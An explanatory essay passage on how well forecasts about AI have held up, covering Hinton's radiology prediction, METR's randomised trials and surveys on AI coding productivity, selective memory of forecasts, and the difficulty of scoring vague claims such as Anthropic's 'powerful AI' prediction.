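Revenue grew faster than people expected, but forecasts of what AI would do to particular kinds of work have often been too early. In the best-known case, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that it might take ten.

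The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to rise by another 26% over 30 years.

These figures refute the advice more clearly than the prediction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the two. Hinton predicted that machines would do better than radiologists, and jobs and salaries don't measure that directly. He also didn't specify whether he meant reading one kind of scan, reading all of them or doing the whole job. Programs could beat people at reading one kind of scan and leave most of the work unchanged. Hinton erred partly by using success at classifying images to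 predict the future of a profession, without forecasting any of the steps between them.

A randomised trial is a cleaner test because its measure was fixed in advance. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's study of 16 programmers who did 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The table applies the average results to a task that takes two hours without AI.

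| | Change in time | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The experts had detailed information about the study, so a vague question doesn't explain their error. A forecast of no effect would have been more accurate than any group's forecast. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but every forecast fell far outside that range.

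Earlier experiments may have misled the experts. Two had found speed-ups of 56% and 21%, but on artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which probably resembled much of what the models had seen in training. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Several of these causes were specific to people with years of experience on mature projects with high standards, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general.

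The predicted speedup may only have come later than forecast. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, and the returning programmers' interval just reaches the experts' original forecast.

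METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. As the tools improve, the people who gain most from them become harder to study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

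Asking people how much AI helps them can't settle a forecast of this kind, though it is cheaper. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, partly because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower figures than any other group. Seven people reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

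### Which forecasts get scored

Published self-grades come from forecasters who are willing to publish them, and those forecasters also decide the unclear cases. The AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report deserve credit for publishing their reasons, which lets others dispute the grades. Cotra delegated much of her grading to two AI models, Fable and Sol, but it still required judgement. For the birthday party prediction, Fable's answer was that AI had probably done it without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that it hadn't, so Cotra had to choose.

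People also remember forecasts selectively. Hinton's remark is famous because it was confident and looks wrong, while dull forecasts that came true are rarely mentioned. Spectacular successes are remembered too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, as someone who in 2021 described the next five years of AI almost correctly. It lists some errors, including a predicted rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen and American chip export controls that he expected in mid-2024 but that came in late 2022. His record is impressive, but its strength as evidence of skill depends on how many other people tried. If 200 people each made ten predictions with an even chance of success, about two of them would get at least nine right by luck.

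Many claims are too vague to score. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out a precise version before anyone could test it. The paper gives that version a probability of about 6%. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to include intermediate predictions, which could show before 2027 whether the forecast was on course.
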